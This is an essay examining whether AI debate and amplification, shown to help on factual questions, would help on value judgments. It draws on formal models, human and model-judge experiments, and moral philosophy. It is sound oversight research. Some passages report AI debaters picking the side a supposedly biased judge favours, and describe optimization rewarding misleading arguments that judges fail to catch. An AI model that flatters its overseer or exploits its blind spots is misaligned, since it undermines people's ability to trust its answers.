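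None of the experiments described so far ran this test, and there are reasons to expect either result. Stanovich and Toplak suggest two possible reasons why open-minded people show as much myside bias as others. They may not notice that their conviction conflicts with good reasoning, or they may notice but find the conviction too strong to set aside. An opponent who points out the conflict would help only in the first case. Also, Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers did not know they were in a study, and people who do know could behave differently.

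Even a good result would be limited, because the test works only when people already agree that a factor is irrelevant, as they do about names. People disagree about whether an employer should consider a criminal record, so an experimenter could not say whether a judge who ignored it had overcome a bias or overlooked a good reason. Consistency is also a weak standard by itself, because a judge who rejected every applicant would meet it.

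Irving also suggests finding two experts who agree on an answer and flipping a coin to decide which of them must argue against it. This would work for ethical questions on which specialists agree. It would show whether debate leads lay judges to the experts' view, but not whether that view is right.

### Comparing formats instead of scoring answers

Irving and Askell doubt that a figure such as "truth-seeking with 90% confidence" would still hold for advanced AI systems. They are more hopeful about comparisons between forms of debate. If one form reliably beats another in experiments, it may also do so elsewhere, and a developer would then know which to use. The same reasoning could apply to moving from factual to value questions.

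Debate has done better than consultancy in most of the experiments with stories and in the one on COVID-19 claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests both methods on ten little-known topics in science and technology, with no text hidden from the judges. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of those in consultancies fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

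Results are less consistent when debate is compared with an unaided judge. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. If changing the judge can turn a gain into a possible loss on factual questions, moving from facts to values might do so too.

Some comparisons need no answer key because everyone can agree that a certain factor should make no difference, as with the résumés. Carro and colleagues ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion, with an AI model as judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favored whoever spoke second. Speaking order has nothing to do with what is right, so this is a reason to prefer debates in which both sides write at the same time.

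Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they had favored beforehand. But when a different AI judge compared pairs of arguments directly, it rated the arguments against those positions as better. An experimenter could check whether persuasiveness or the judge's ratings went with correct verdicts if the questions were factual, but on a moral dilemma someone has to decide which measure matters before they can say which debates were better.

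### Declining to answer

Supporters of debate do not claim that it can settle every moral question. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debater may argue that a question has no clear answer, but the judge should reward this only if the debater can justify it. In their vacation example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob must name an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by an incomparable advantage of Alaska.

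The rule is hard to set correctly. If claiming ignorance always won, debate would be useless, but developers would notice. They might not notice when a debater wrongly claims ignorance in a particular case and the opponent is too weak to show it. The danger seems greater for value questions, because a debater can almost always say truthfully that thoughtful people disagree. In the debate about the injection room, a debater could concede every fact and still argue that nobody knows the right w. If that argument always won, the system would answer the factual questions and leave the value judgment to people. That may be a sensible way to use debate, but it would not carry the gains over to value judgments.

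When a system recognizes such a disagreement, Irving and Askell suggest that it choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. They believe inaction is usually a safe fallback, one that may not be the best choice but leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system.

They also describe a case in which this fails. A driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right around an obstacle and has no time to think. Irving would avoid such cases partly by not using very capable systems for fast tasks like driving at first. He told the Future of Life Institute that humanity can take its time over the largest ethical questions, and called this "a very strong assumption about the world". His interviewer replied that the assumption holds only if people coordinate and nobody has an incentive to act first.

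Waiting can do harm in slower decisions too. While the council deliberates, the injection room stays closed, which is the outcome its opponents want. On the agreed figures, each year of delay leads to five more deaths. A hospital with one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it cannot wait that long. In both cases, inaction means choosing one of the disputed options, so someone has to judge whether inaction is acceptable before the system can use it as a fallback.

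## The case that the gains depend on checkable facts

The opposite view is that debate works on factual questions because an opponent can cite facts that contradict a false claim. If this explains the gains, they should fade once everyone agrees on the facts, since the debaters would have no such evidence left to cite.

### Two debates followed to the last step

Suppose the council considering an injection room first debates whether burglaries would increase on the surrounding streets. Bob says they would, because burglaries rose in another city after it opened such a room. Alice replies that they rose across that city but fell near the room. Bob says they fell there only because the police sent extra patrols, and Alice says there were none. The judge can check the patrol log. If it lists no extra patrols, Bob loses the point, even if the judge dislikes the whole project.

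Now suppose everyone accepts the earlier figures of five deaths prevented a year and 20 units of disturbance for the neighbors. Alice says that five lives matter more than a noisy street. Bob says that a city must never make an illegal act safer. Alice points out that the city keeps life rings beside a reservoir where swimming is illegal. Bob answers that a life ring helps people already in trouble, whereas the nurse would stand by while people broke the law. Alice says this difference doesn't matter when lives are at stake, but Bob disagrees.

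The value debate has also narrowed the dispute, but only to another value judgment. The judge can't check a log to find out whether the difference matters, so two equally careful judges could decide differently.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe three ways a debate can end: a debater contradicts their own answer, contradicts an earlier statement, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to verify. Value debates can end in a contradiction, but a pure value dispute never reaches a claim the judge can verify against something outside the debate.

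Some of the factual results fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate when they saw only verified quotations, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only the judges who tested the critic's objections. Neither team compared questions that have checkable answers with questions that don't, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### A model of when honesty wins

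Kovařík and Carey also built a mathematical model of debate. In its simplest version, a world x is a long list of features x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f(x), also between 0 and 1. For the burglary question, the features could be crime reports and patrol numbers, with f(x) = 1 if burglaries would increase and 0 if they would not. The debate then runs as follows:

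1. Both debaters see the whole world. The judge knows only how likely each possible world is.
2. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂.
3. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N rounds, which makes 2N features in all.
4. The judge calculates f̂, the expected value of f(x) given those features.
5. The first debater receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second receives the negative of that amount. Whoever gave the answer closer to the judge's final belief wins.

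The judge can verify any single feature, so a debater who lied about one would lose as soon as the opponent pointed to it. Kovařík and Carey therefore leave such lies out of the model. The debaters can still mislead by choosing what to reveal, because the judge does not take into account that they chose the evidence.

The error of a debate is |f(x) − a|, the distance between the true answer f(x) and the winning answer a. Truth-telling counts as favored if this error is zero whenever both debaters play as well as possible. That is guaranteed when the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the guarantee fails. In the worst case the winning answer is as wrong as possible, and for some questions the average error is ½.

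Three kinds of question cause trouble for debate. Some are unfair to the honest debater. If a plan is safe only when ten conditions hold, the honest debater has to show all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. Others are unstable, because each new fact can reverse the verdict and the judge ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last. In the third kind, a dishonest debater keeps raising problems that sound serious and take a turn or more to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

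Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers makes a big difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from favoring the truth. The moral debates run by Carro and colleagues would fail this test, since their AI judge favored whoever spoke second. But the test estimates how far verdicts may be from a true answer, and it is unclear what that distance would mean for a moral dilemma.

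In Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, an error can only be defined relative to a true answer. They can include some subjective questions, such as which restaurant to visit, by measuring error as how dissatisfied the diner would be. This is reasonable because the diner will eat the meal and find out. They also mention debates about which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. For that question, someone must first decide what counts as a benefit and how much each person's benefit matters, and the model takes those decisions as given.

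It also needs a judge who starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly. Kovařík and Carey suggest representing a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities. Two council members could be unbiased in this sense and agree on every probability, yet still differ in w, the amount of disturbance they would accept to prevent one death.

The difference is clearest when a debate consists of pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey treat each argument in such a debate as a separate piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The judge's belief, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, is then a sum:

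final log-odds = initial log-odds + e₁ + e₂ + … , where eⱼ = log[P(xⱼ | yes) / P(xⱼ | no)].

Each fact has a correct weight, eⱼ, which depends on how much more likely that fact would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. A crime report has such a weight in the burglary debate. The council also adds up pros and cons when it decides whether to open the room, but the weight of a death against a disturbed street is not a ratio of probabilities. A judge who gives the death an unusual weight has not made a mistake as the model defines one.

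Later theory still assumes that there is a true answer. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, formal work on scalable oversight assumes that people's true preferences form a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. Someone who doubts that debate can settle value questions may well doubt that such a function exists.

### Honest disagreement and undetected errors

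Much of the gain in the story experiments probably came from debaters passing on the hidden text to the judge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, noted that the gains had not yet generalized to setups with little or no information gap. Elasky and colleagues have since found gains without a gap, but on tasks where the judge could test an objection. A moral dilemma has no hidden text and no such test, and Carro and colleagues point out that the debaters don't have the answer either. The debaters may know arguments the judge has never heard, which is a kind of information gap, but the judge still can't look up how much those arguments should count.

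Another difficulty is that everyone in a value debate may be sincere. Alice and Bob both believed what they said about the life rings, so the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie does not apply to them. Carro and colleagues try to apply it to moral questions by counting a debater as lying when it argues against its own belief. They asked four AI models about 300 scenarios, five times each, then reworded the scenarios and asked again. They kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models were more persuasive when defending their own views, and the researchers take this as support for the claim.

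At most, this shows that debate favors debaters who argue for what they believe, and their beliefs may be false. Carro and colleagues say that in a factual debate, a debater convinced of a false answer could defend it as well as the opponent defends the true one. Two models with opposite moral views can likewise both believe what they argue.

The problem becomes worse if developers train debaters on the judge's verdicts, because this rewards whatever convinces the judge. Carro and colleagues told models that their judge held views that conflicted with their own, then asked which side they wanted to defend. One model that had put duty above retribution, for example, was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side the judge would supposedly like over the one they had favored themselves. Training on verdicts could strengthen this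 tendency, but the experiment involved no training and so doesn't show that it does.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, explains that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a debater can use 100 misleading arguments and the judge sees through 95 of them. Training discourages those 95 and rewards the other five. Accuracy figures exposed reward hacking in mathematics, but a developer would have no such figures to reveal this problem on a value question.

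One response is to design debates that tolerate some mistakes by the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses a debate in which an argument wins only if it would survive errors in a small fraction ε of the judge's answers. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no true answers. Researchers could at least estimate it for factual questions by using similar questions whose answers they know, but for value questions they would first have to agree on what an error is.

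### Debates that might never finish

Some of these difficulties would remain even if moral questions had true answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, compares philosophy with mathematics in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. A proof can settle any mathematical debate, perhaps after another round or two to find and fix flaws in it. In philosophy, perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every problem.

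Wei Dai's analogy is a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier output. It may reach the right answer and never change it again, but someone watching cannot tell whether it has finished. Wei Dai raises the possibility, without proving it, that moral debate has the same problem. A judge who stops after ten rounds would not know whether an eleventh would have reversed the verdict. Kovařík and Carey's unstable debates also have this problem. In their model it disappears once there are as many rounds as relevant features, but nobody knows how many considerations are relevant to a moral question.

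In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai said one promising approach was to understand philosophical reasoning well enough for an AI system to "distinguish between good arguments and merely persuasive arguments". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic that careful overseers could solve such problems with help from an AI system that defers to them. Wei Dai replied that working out how to do philosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so a system that is bad at philosophy would not help much. The system might also need to ask its overseers about many things, and some questions could distort their values.

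Shah answered that those questions would presumably distort people's values even if people thought of them without AI. He is right that people had no reliable test for good moral arguments before AI debate. But a debater trained to win would search for persuasive arguments much harder than most people do, so the lack of a test matters more in AI debate.

### Researchers who limit their claims to facts

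Samuel Bowman worked on the hidden-story experiments at New York University. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he said his goal was to get AI models to "reliably, correctly answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer". He wants debaters to support factual claims with evidence, such as scientific papers or code that the judge can run. If neither side makes a fully satisfactory case, he wants the judge to stay at 50–50, even if one side argued much better than the other. Bowman expects that successful cases will often be "pretty close to a proof" and accepts that many debates will end without a verdict. A judge who followed this rule on a pure value question would probably never leave 50–50.

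Bowman's plan for training judges also depends on known answers. Judges would practice on questions that researchers can check, find out when they were wrong, and move on to harder subjects. Bowman calls it a big open question whether their skill would carry over, even between factual subjects. After months of work with the student debaters, judges were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7% of the story questions. He suspects that repeated correction can teach careful judges to avoid most fallacies, but says that if it can't remove some blind spots, "none of this works". Nobody has an answer key for value questions, so judges couldn't be corrected this way. Bowman says only that his research has a different goal, not that debate must fail on such questions.

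Buhl and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, are more explicit. Their sketch sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe to use for research inside an AI company. They exclude questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements". The argument needs human judges who reliably reward correct answers, and they restrict it to questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, helped propose debate in 2018 as a way to learn human goals and preferences. This doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind, because the sketch covers only one narrow use.

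Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues directly against expecting transfer when groups of AI models discuss public issues such as climate policy or bioethics. On tasks with a verifiable solution, such groups often succeed by checking and improving one model's answer. On issues where people reasonably hold different values, there is no such solution to improve towards, so success depends on how well the group takes different considerations into account. This is a different skill, and Flechtner concludes that there is "no principled reason to expect the transfer".

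His argument applies to debate only by analogy, since his groups have no opposing advocates and no judge. It also shows only that success on facts is poor evidence of success on values, not that debate will fail. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, written by supporters of debate, similarly warns that problems on the human side may appear only in realistic settings, such as discussions of value-laden questions. There is little direct evidence either way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions only one earlier debate experiment on subjective questions, by Carro and colleagues.

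### How far the replies reach

Supporters of transfer can reply that moral arguments can be refuted too. The life rings were a counterexample to Bob's principle, and he had to narrow it. People can also contradict themselves in how they weigh lives saved against disturbance, as with the noisy fire station, even when the project they accepted is the quieter one. Suppose a council member supports a fire station that would save two lives a year and cause only 12 units of disturbance, but opposes the injection room. By the earlier rule, w × d > n, supporting the station requires 2w > 12, so w is above 6. Opposing the room requires 5w ≤ 20, so w is at most 4. One of the two verdicts has to change unless some other difference between the projects matters.

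This improves a value judgment, so debate can still help once the facts are settled. But the contradiction does not show which verdict to change. The member could support the injection room or decide that the fire station was a mistake. In the debate about counting primes, the debaters can trace a contradiction to a number that the judge can test. Kovařík and Carey expect consistency to help debaters who describe the world truthfully, which makes sense for facts. With values, one member can apply w = 3 to every decision and another w = 10 without either contradicting themselves, so refutation cannot decide between them.

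Another reply is that many factual debates also end in a judgment of plausibility. Bowman says the story questions require some holistic understanding of what happened, and in some debates the right answer depended on an inference beyond the text. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, so debate can help even when the judge can't settle the last step by checking the text directly.

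However, researchers needed an answer key to learn that the judges' sense of what was plausible was usually good enough. A judge in training could also use the key to see where that sense failed. The reply therefore weakens the claim that every debate needs a final check, but someone still has to be able to check enough similar verdicts to know whether judges can be trusted.

By that standard, some factual questions are as difficult as value judgments. Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues argue that AI safety research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is judging how confident a developer should be, given a set of experiments, that a new system is safe. This is a factual question, but the first clear evidence that the developer was overconfident may come after the system is in use. Excluding value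 judgments, as Buhl and colleagues did in 2025, does not remove questions like this one.

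## The case that the considered verdict is itself the standard

The lack of an answer key for value questions matters only if those questions have answers independent of the judge's considered verdict, and one can deny that they do. On this view, the right verdict on the injection room is whatever the judge would conclude after deliberating well, so a judge who has deliberated well cannot have reached the wrong one. Researchers would then not need a check outside the judge, but they would still need an account of good deliberation and some reason to think that debate provides it.

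### The answer a person would give without limitations

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* comes close to this view, since its standard is the answer a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and no uncorrected biases. Irving and Askell leave open whether some actions are objectively good in a way that most people fail to recognize, but they say nobody can yet use this sense of "good" as a training target.

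Such a person would end up in reflective equilibrium, where their principles no longer conflict with their judgments about cases and further reflection changes neither. On the way there, they can revise a principle to fit a judgment or a judgment to fit a principle. Bob narrowed his principle about illegal acts because he didn't want to give up the life rings beside the reservoir. If he had been more sure of the principle, he could have called for the city to remove them.

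Under this standard, a verdict can be mistaken even if there is no independent moral truth. Suppose a council member supports the room because she thinks it would prevent five deaths a year. If it would prevent none, and she would oppose it if she learned this, her present verdict is wrong by her own standard.

Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human is a perfectly rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell". Moral judgments come from many areas of the brain, and reasoning plays only a limited part. If someone removed all the biases, there might be no settled set of values underneath.

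The right answer can also depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be correct in one community and not in another. Irving and Askell suggest finding out by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, rather than how much most players do return. They also expect people to still disagree at reflective equilibrium, so a considered verdict is always that of a particular person or community.

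### Three kinds of procedure

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sorts procedures by whether the outcome has a standard independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to meet it. The last column of the table adds the closest kind of debate.

| Kind of procedure | Separate standard? | Sure to meet it? | Rawls's example | Closest debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | Dividing a cake | Counting primes, with flawless players |
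| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial | Questions about a hidden story |
| Pure | No | Does not apply | A series of fair bets | Value questions, if the considered verdict is the standard |

If a fair division of the cake is an equal one, the person who cuts it should take the last piece, because this gives them a reason to cut equal slices. A trial is meant to convict defendants if and only if they committed the crime, but even a court that follows every rule will sometimes convict an innocent person. Bets aren't meant to reach a particular result. If the bets favor nobody, the players enter them freely and no one cheats, then any final distribution of the money is fair, even if one player loses everything.

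Debate on factual questions is an imperfect procedure because it can reach the wrong answer, as a trial can convict an innocent person. In the hidden-story experiments, judges were wrong in 12 to 16% of debates. If the considered verdict is itself the standard, a debate about values can fail only if someone breaks the rules or the conditions are unfair, for example because one debater is far more skilled than the other.

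Rawls also requires that people actually carry out a pure procedure for its result to count as fair, which is a problem for this view. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair. But Irving and Askell's standard is the verdict of a deliberation that nobody will ever hold. And in the original proposal, a trained system can give its answer without holding a debate.

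Someone who takes the considered verdict as the standard therefore has to say which verdict they mean. If it is the one an unlimited judge would reach, then a real debate, with three rounds and a tired judge, is again an imperfect procedure, because it can produce a different verdict. Only the ideal deliberation has no standard outside itself. If it is instead the verdict of the debate that actually took place, then that debate can't be wrong, but neither can one that a skilled manipulator won within the rules, and it makes no sense to ask whether debate improves people's verdicts. And if a system predicted the verdict and skipped the debate, there would be no verdict for its prediction to match.

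Utilitarians would not accept even the ideal deliberation as a pure procedure. As Rawls notes, they have a separate standard for judging any distribution, which is whether it produces the greatest net balance of satisfaction. A utilitarian on the council would say that the others had deliberated perfectly and still got the injection room wrong. Anyone who calls the procedure pure is therefore taking a side in moral philosophy.

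Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, examines the similar idea that a civil court's judgment is fair if the process was fair. He considers a process the parties actually accept and one they would accept under ideal conditions, and objects that neither takes account of accuracy or cost. The same objection applies to the council. If the judge relies on a wrong estimate of deaths, the debate has gone badly even if both sides had equal time. At most, then, the procedure could be pure for w, the disturbance a member would accept to prevent one death. It remains imperfect for d, the number of deaths, and n, the amount of disturbance.

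### Different disputes, different procedures

In 1978 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that disputes with different aims need different procedures. They wrote after a decade of American proposals for a "science court" that would settle the factual questions behind public policy outside politics. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out their theory and tests parts of it.

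Thibaut and Walker distinguish two kinds of dispute. In a cognitive conflict, everyone gains from finding the correct answer, as scientists ideally do when they disagree about an experiment. In a conflict of interest, such as a quarrel between two heirs over an estate, whatever one side gains the other loses. The parties will never agree that one division is "correct", so the aim is justice, meaning a fair outcome reached by a fair process.

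Thibaut and Walker classify procedures by who determines the outcome (decision control) and who chooses the evidence (process control). In an inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the court does both. Thibaut and Walker recommend this for cognitive conflicts, because one neutral investigator can search for evidence systematically. In an adversarial procedure, common in the United States and England, the court decides but the parties investigate and present their own cases. Their evidence may be biased, but they can explain their situation in full and are more likely to feel that the result was fair. Thibaut and Walker therefore recommend this procedure for conflicts of interest, based partly on laboratory experiments.

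Debate is adversarial because the debaters choose the evidence and the judge decides. Amplification is closer to the inquisitorial model because the same person chooses the subquestions and combines the answers. If the theory applies to AI, amplification would be better suited to questions of fact and debate to conflicts over values, but researchers have tested debate almost entirely on factual questions.

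Debate's good results against consultancy don't refute the theory, because a consultant argues for an assigned answer instead of investigating neutrally. A judge who reads the source directly is a better comparison, and Kenton and colleagues found that such judges did better than those who relied on debate.

But the theory gives little support to using AI debaters for value questions. Thibaut and Walker favor adversarial procedures because they let people with something at stake put their own case. The neighbors of the injection room and the people who would use it have something at stake, but an AI debater doesn't. To get that benefit, those people would need a say in what the debaters argue, and we can't tell from accuracy on factual questions whether they had one. Also, not every value judgment is a conflict of interest. Someone deciding whether to break a promise may have reasons on both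 sides but no opponent.

Thibaut and Walker propose two stages for mixed disputes like the injection room. The council would first hold a neutral inquiry into d and n, then an adversarial hearing on how to weigh them. Critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate facts from moral questions so cleanly. Sevier also rejects a sharp division between kinds of dispute. Thibaut and Walker had classed all legal cases as conflicts of interest, but in Sevier's experiments people saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly about truth. They saw liability as a matter of truth and punishment as a matter of justice. They were also more willing to accept a court's decision when the procedure suited the dispute. This supports using different procedures for facts and values if the aim is public acceptance, but people may accept a bad decision.

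### One judge, two considered verdicts

Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar standard for a person's own good. Norlin (1995) summarizes the idea, called a "full-information account", as the view that your good is roughly what you would choose for yourself if you fully grasped, in imagination as well as intellect, your situation and the lives you could lead. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton defended versions of it. Its critics include Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel, who calls the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994).

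One objection is that what an informed person wants may depend on the order in which they learned things. The order matters little for a list of facts. But grasping a life in imagination requires going through something like the experience of living it, and experiences change people. Someone who worked as a nurse in an injection room and then lived above one might end up with different priorities from someone who did the same things in reverse.

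Dana, the council member whose verdicts on the fire station and the injection room conflict, shows how this might happen to a judge. Supporting the station (two lives saved a year, 12 units of disturbance) makes sense only if w is above 6, while opposing the room (five lives, 20 units) makes sense only if w is at most 4. Two people are waiting to speak to her: a woman whose brother died of an overdose, and a man who lives on the street where the room would open.

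If Dana hears the sister first, she concludes that she has been undervaluing the lives of drug users. She then sees the neighbor's complaint as a reason to pay for better soundproofing. She settles on w = 7 and supports both projects, since 7 × 5 = 35 is more than 20 and 7 × 2 = 14 is more than 12.

If she hears the neighbor first, she concludes that the council too readily makes a few residents carry burdens for everyone else, and that the fire station was a mistake. She then sees the sister's loss as a reason to spend more on treatment. She settles on w = 3 and opposes both projects, since 3 × 5 = 15 is less than 20 and 3 × 2 = 6 is less than 12.

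Either way, Dana has heard the same two people, her verdicts are consistent, and hearing either speaker again changes nothing. Even if she learned how the other order would have affected her, she would be glad to have avoided becoming callous (if w = 7) or sentimental (if w = 3). Her two possible verdicts on the room are opposites, yet both seem to meet the definition of reflective equilibrium.

On factual questions, letting the first speaker set the terms is a bias that good deliberation would remove. In Kovařík and Carey's model of pros and cons, the judge adds up the weights of the evidence, and e₁ + e₂ equals e₂ + e₁, so a judge whose final belief depends on the order has made a mistake. On a value question like Dana's, though, nobody can say that she gave the sister's story too much weight without some idea of the correct weight, and on the view under discussion there isn't one until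 she has finished deliberating. Requiring her to ignore the order would not help, because that requirement does not determine which w she should adopt.

Dana is invented, and experiments would be needed to find out how often real people resemble her. If many do, debate loses one of its justifications. Irving and Askell treat a single debate between strong players as evidence that other lines of argument would not have changed the result. With a judge like Dana, strong play under fixed rules may still produce a definite winner, but changing the rule about who speaks first could change who wins.

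Rosati also objects that becoming fully informed might change a person's motivations so much that the informed self's wishes have no authority over the original person. Beaulieu partly defends the account against her objections in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati had argued that people may hold ideals about who to become that conflict with their current motivations, and Beaulieu replies that the account can count those ideals among the person's motivations. If Dana already wanted to be someone who notices people whom others ignore, that ideal would give her a reason to trust one path over the other. It would not help if she also wanted to be someone who never asks a few people to bear a burden for everyone else's benefit.

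### Who decides what good deliberation is?

Defenders of the considered verdict could try to rule out one of Dana's paths as poor deliberation. They would then need a rule for telling good deliberation from bad, and without an independent moral truth, they can't choose that rule by how often it leads to right answers.

They could ask Dana which way of deliberating she trusts, but she may be as torn about this as about the injection room. And if her present opinion determines which way is right, she can't be mistaken about it, although people often discover that they have been thinking about a problem in the wrong way.

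They could instead ask which way of deliberating Dana would trust after good deliberation, but this is circular. Her approval of the process afterwards is not enough either. A person who joins a cult usually approves of having joined, and Dana approves of whichever path she took.

A more modest approach is to improve the judge in small steps. The first steps might be to let Dana get a good night's sleep, correct the figures she has wrong, and ask her what she would need next to think better. The improved Dana then chooses the next step. This resembles amplification, and it doesn't require describing an ideal judge from the start. Few people would object to the early steps. But eventually she would have to decide, for example, whether to spend a week with bereaved families or with the residents of the street, and that choice could determine her verdict.

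### What the replies give up

Some defenders accept that both of Dana's verdicts are permissible. Their view still rules out many verdicts, because her verdict depends on the path only if the room would prevent three to six deaths a year. If it would prevent seven instead of five, she would support it on either path, because 3 × 7 = 21 is more than 20. If it would prevent only two, she would oppose it on either path, because 7 × 2 = 14 is less than 20.

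Under this reply, the remaining questions have no single answer, but the council still has to decide them. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that views of this kind produce too many ideal selves to tell an actual person what to do, and looks for a solution that keeps the standard subjective. The reply also creates a problem for training, because a debate needs a winner. If both verdicts are permissible, the system will be rewarded for the one that the judge's particular path happened to favor. A debater that learned to control the path could then choose the outcome without defending an impermissible answer.

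A stricter reply counts a verdict as right only if the judge would reach it on every acceptable path. Dana's support for the room would count at seven deaths, and neither of her verdicts would count at five. This standard would leave unanswered many of the questions where people most want help. It would also be hard to apply in full. Ten speakers can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so researchers could test only a sample. And even if every path led to the same verdict, it could still reflect a prejudice that Dana brought to all of them.

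The council could also fix the procedure in advance, for example by agreeing that residents speak first and families second, each for an hour, and that members vote a week later. The verdict would then be fair in the way that the result of fair bets is fair, and Dana could not complain that another order would have led her to a different verdict. But the verdict would no longer show what she values on reflection, only what the agreed procedure produced. Members who can guess the effect of the order will also argue about the order. They could settle it fairly by tossing a coin, but whether five people die each year might then depend on the toss. People who never agreed to the procedure, such as someone who starts using drugs next year, would also have to live with the result.

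Agreement would also restrict how an AI system could be used. Rawls's requirement means the council has to hold the hearing and can't replace it with a system that predicts the outcome. The members could agree beforehand to accept the prediction instead, but then they would need to know how often such predictions are right. That is a factual question, and they could answer it only by holding some of the hearings and comparing the outcomes with the predictions.

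## Whether value questions can be split into parts

In amplification, value judgments enter mainly when a person combines the answers to the subquestions, and experiments have tested that step least. Most of the experiments used problems with a known answer, where nobody had to weigh one value against another.

### Splitting problems that have an answer

In autumn 2018 the research organization Ought ran a relay for 103 volunteer programmers. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that the programmers started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

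The players had no practice and many problems got only a few turns, so the low score is weak evidence about what splitting can achieve. What helped and hindered the players is more informative. One player recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, of 41 players, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end because the program had grown too large for anyone to find it in ten minutes.

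Ought (2020) later tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step of it. For each of 49 film reviews, an expert who had read the whole review wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each participant then estimated how likely their step was to hold. The experimenters combined these estimates using a weakest-link rule, which accepted the claim only if every step seemed likely.

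Accuracy was 55% when participants saw the claim alone, 65% when they also had quotations, and 69% when the case included subclaims. But Ought chose the cut-offs for "likely" after seeing the data, and other cut-offs gave accuracies between 55% and 67% for cases with subclaims. Participants also often disagreed widely about the same step. The results don't show whether adding subclaims helped.

Some failures came from evidence that is hard to divide. In one review, a paragraph describes a series of small insults that wear down the heroine. The whole paragraph suggests that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence does, so a short quotation can't show it. Ought expects larger argument trees to help with such cases.

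What a critic thought of a film is still a factual question. The weakest-link rule suits it because the argument for a fact may fail if one step fails. The rule wouldn't suit a hospital's choice of a patient for three separate reasons, because the choice could still be right even if one reason were weak.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody could locate

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI describe debates they ran between people in late 2019 on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates were unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem into claims that were each true but together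 led to the wrong answer.

The researchers then had each round focus on one disputed claim, so the judge only had to decide a small point at the end. This exposed a harder problem when Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. On the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue for one pipe. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

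In a follow-up from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument. It contains a few errors among so many steps that neither debater can find them. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of catching the error is 1%. Rejecting every long argument is no solution, because honest arguments can be just as long and depend on every step. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 steps should be only about 74% sure that all of them hold, if errors are independent:

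0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

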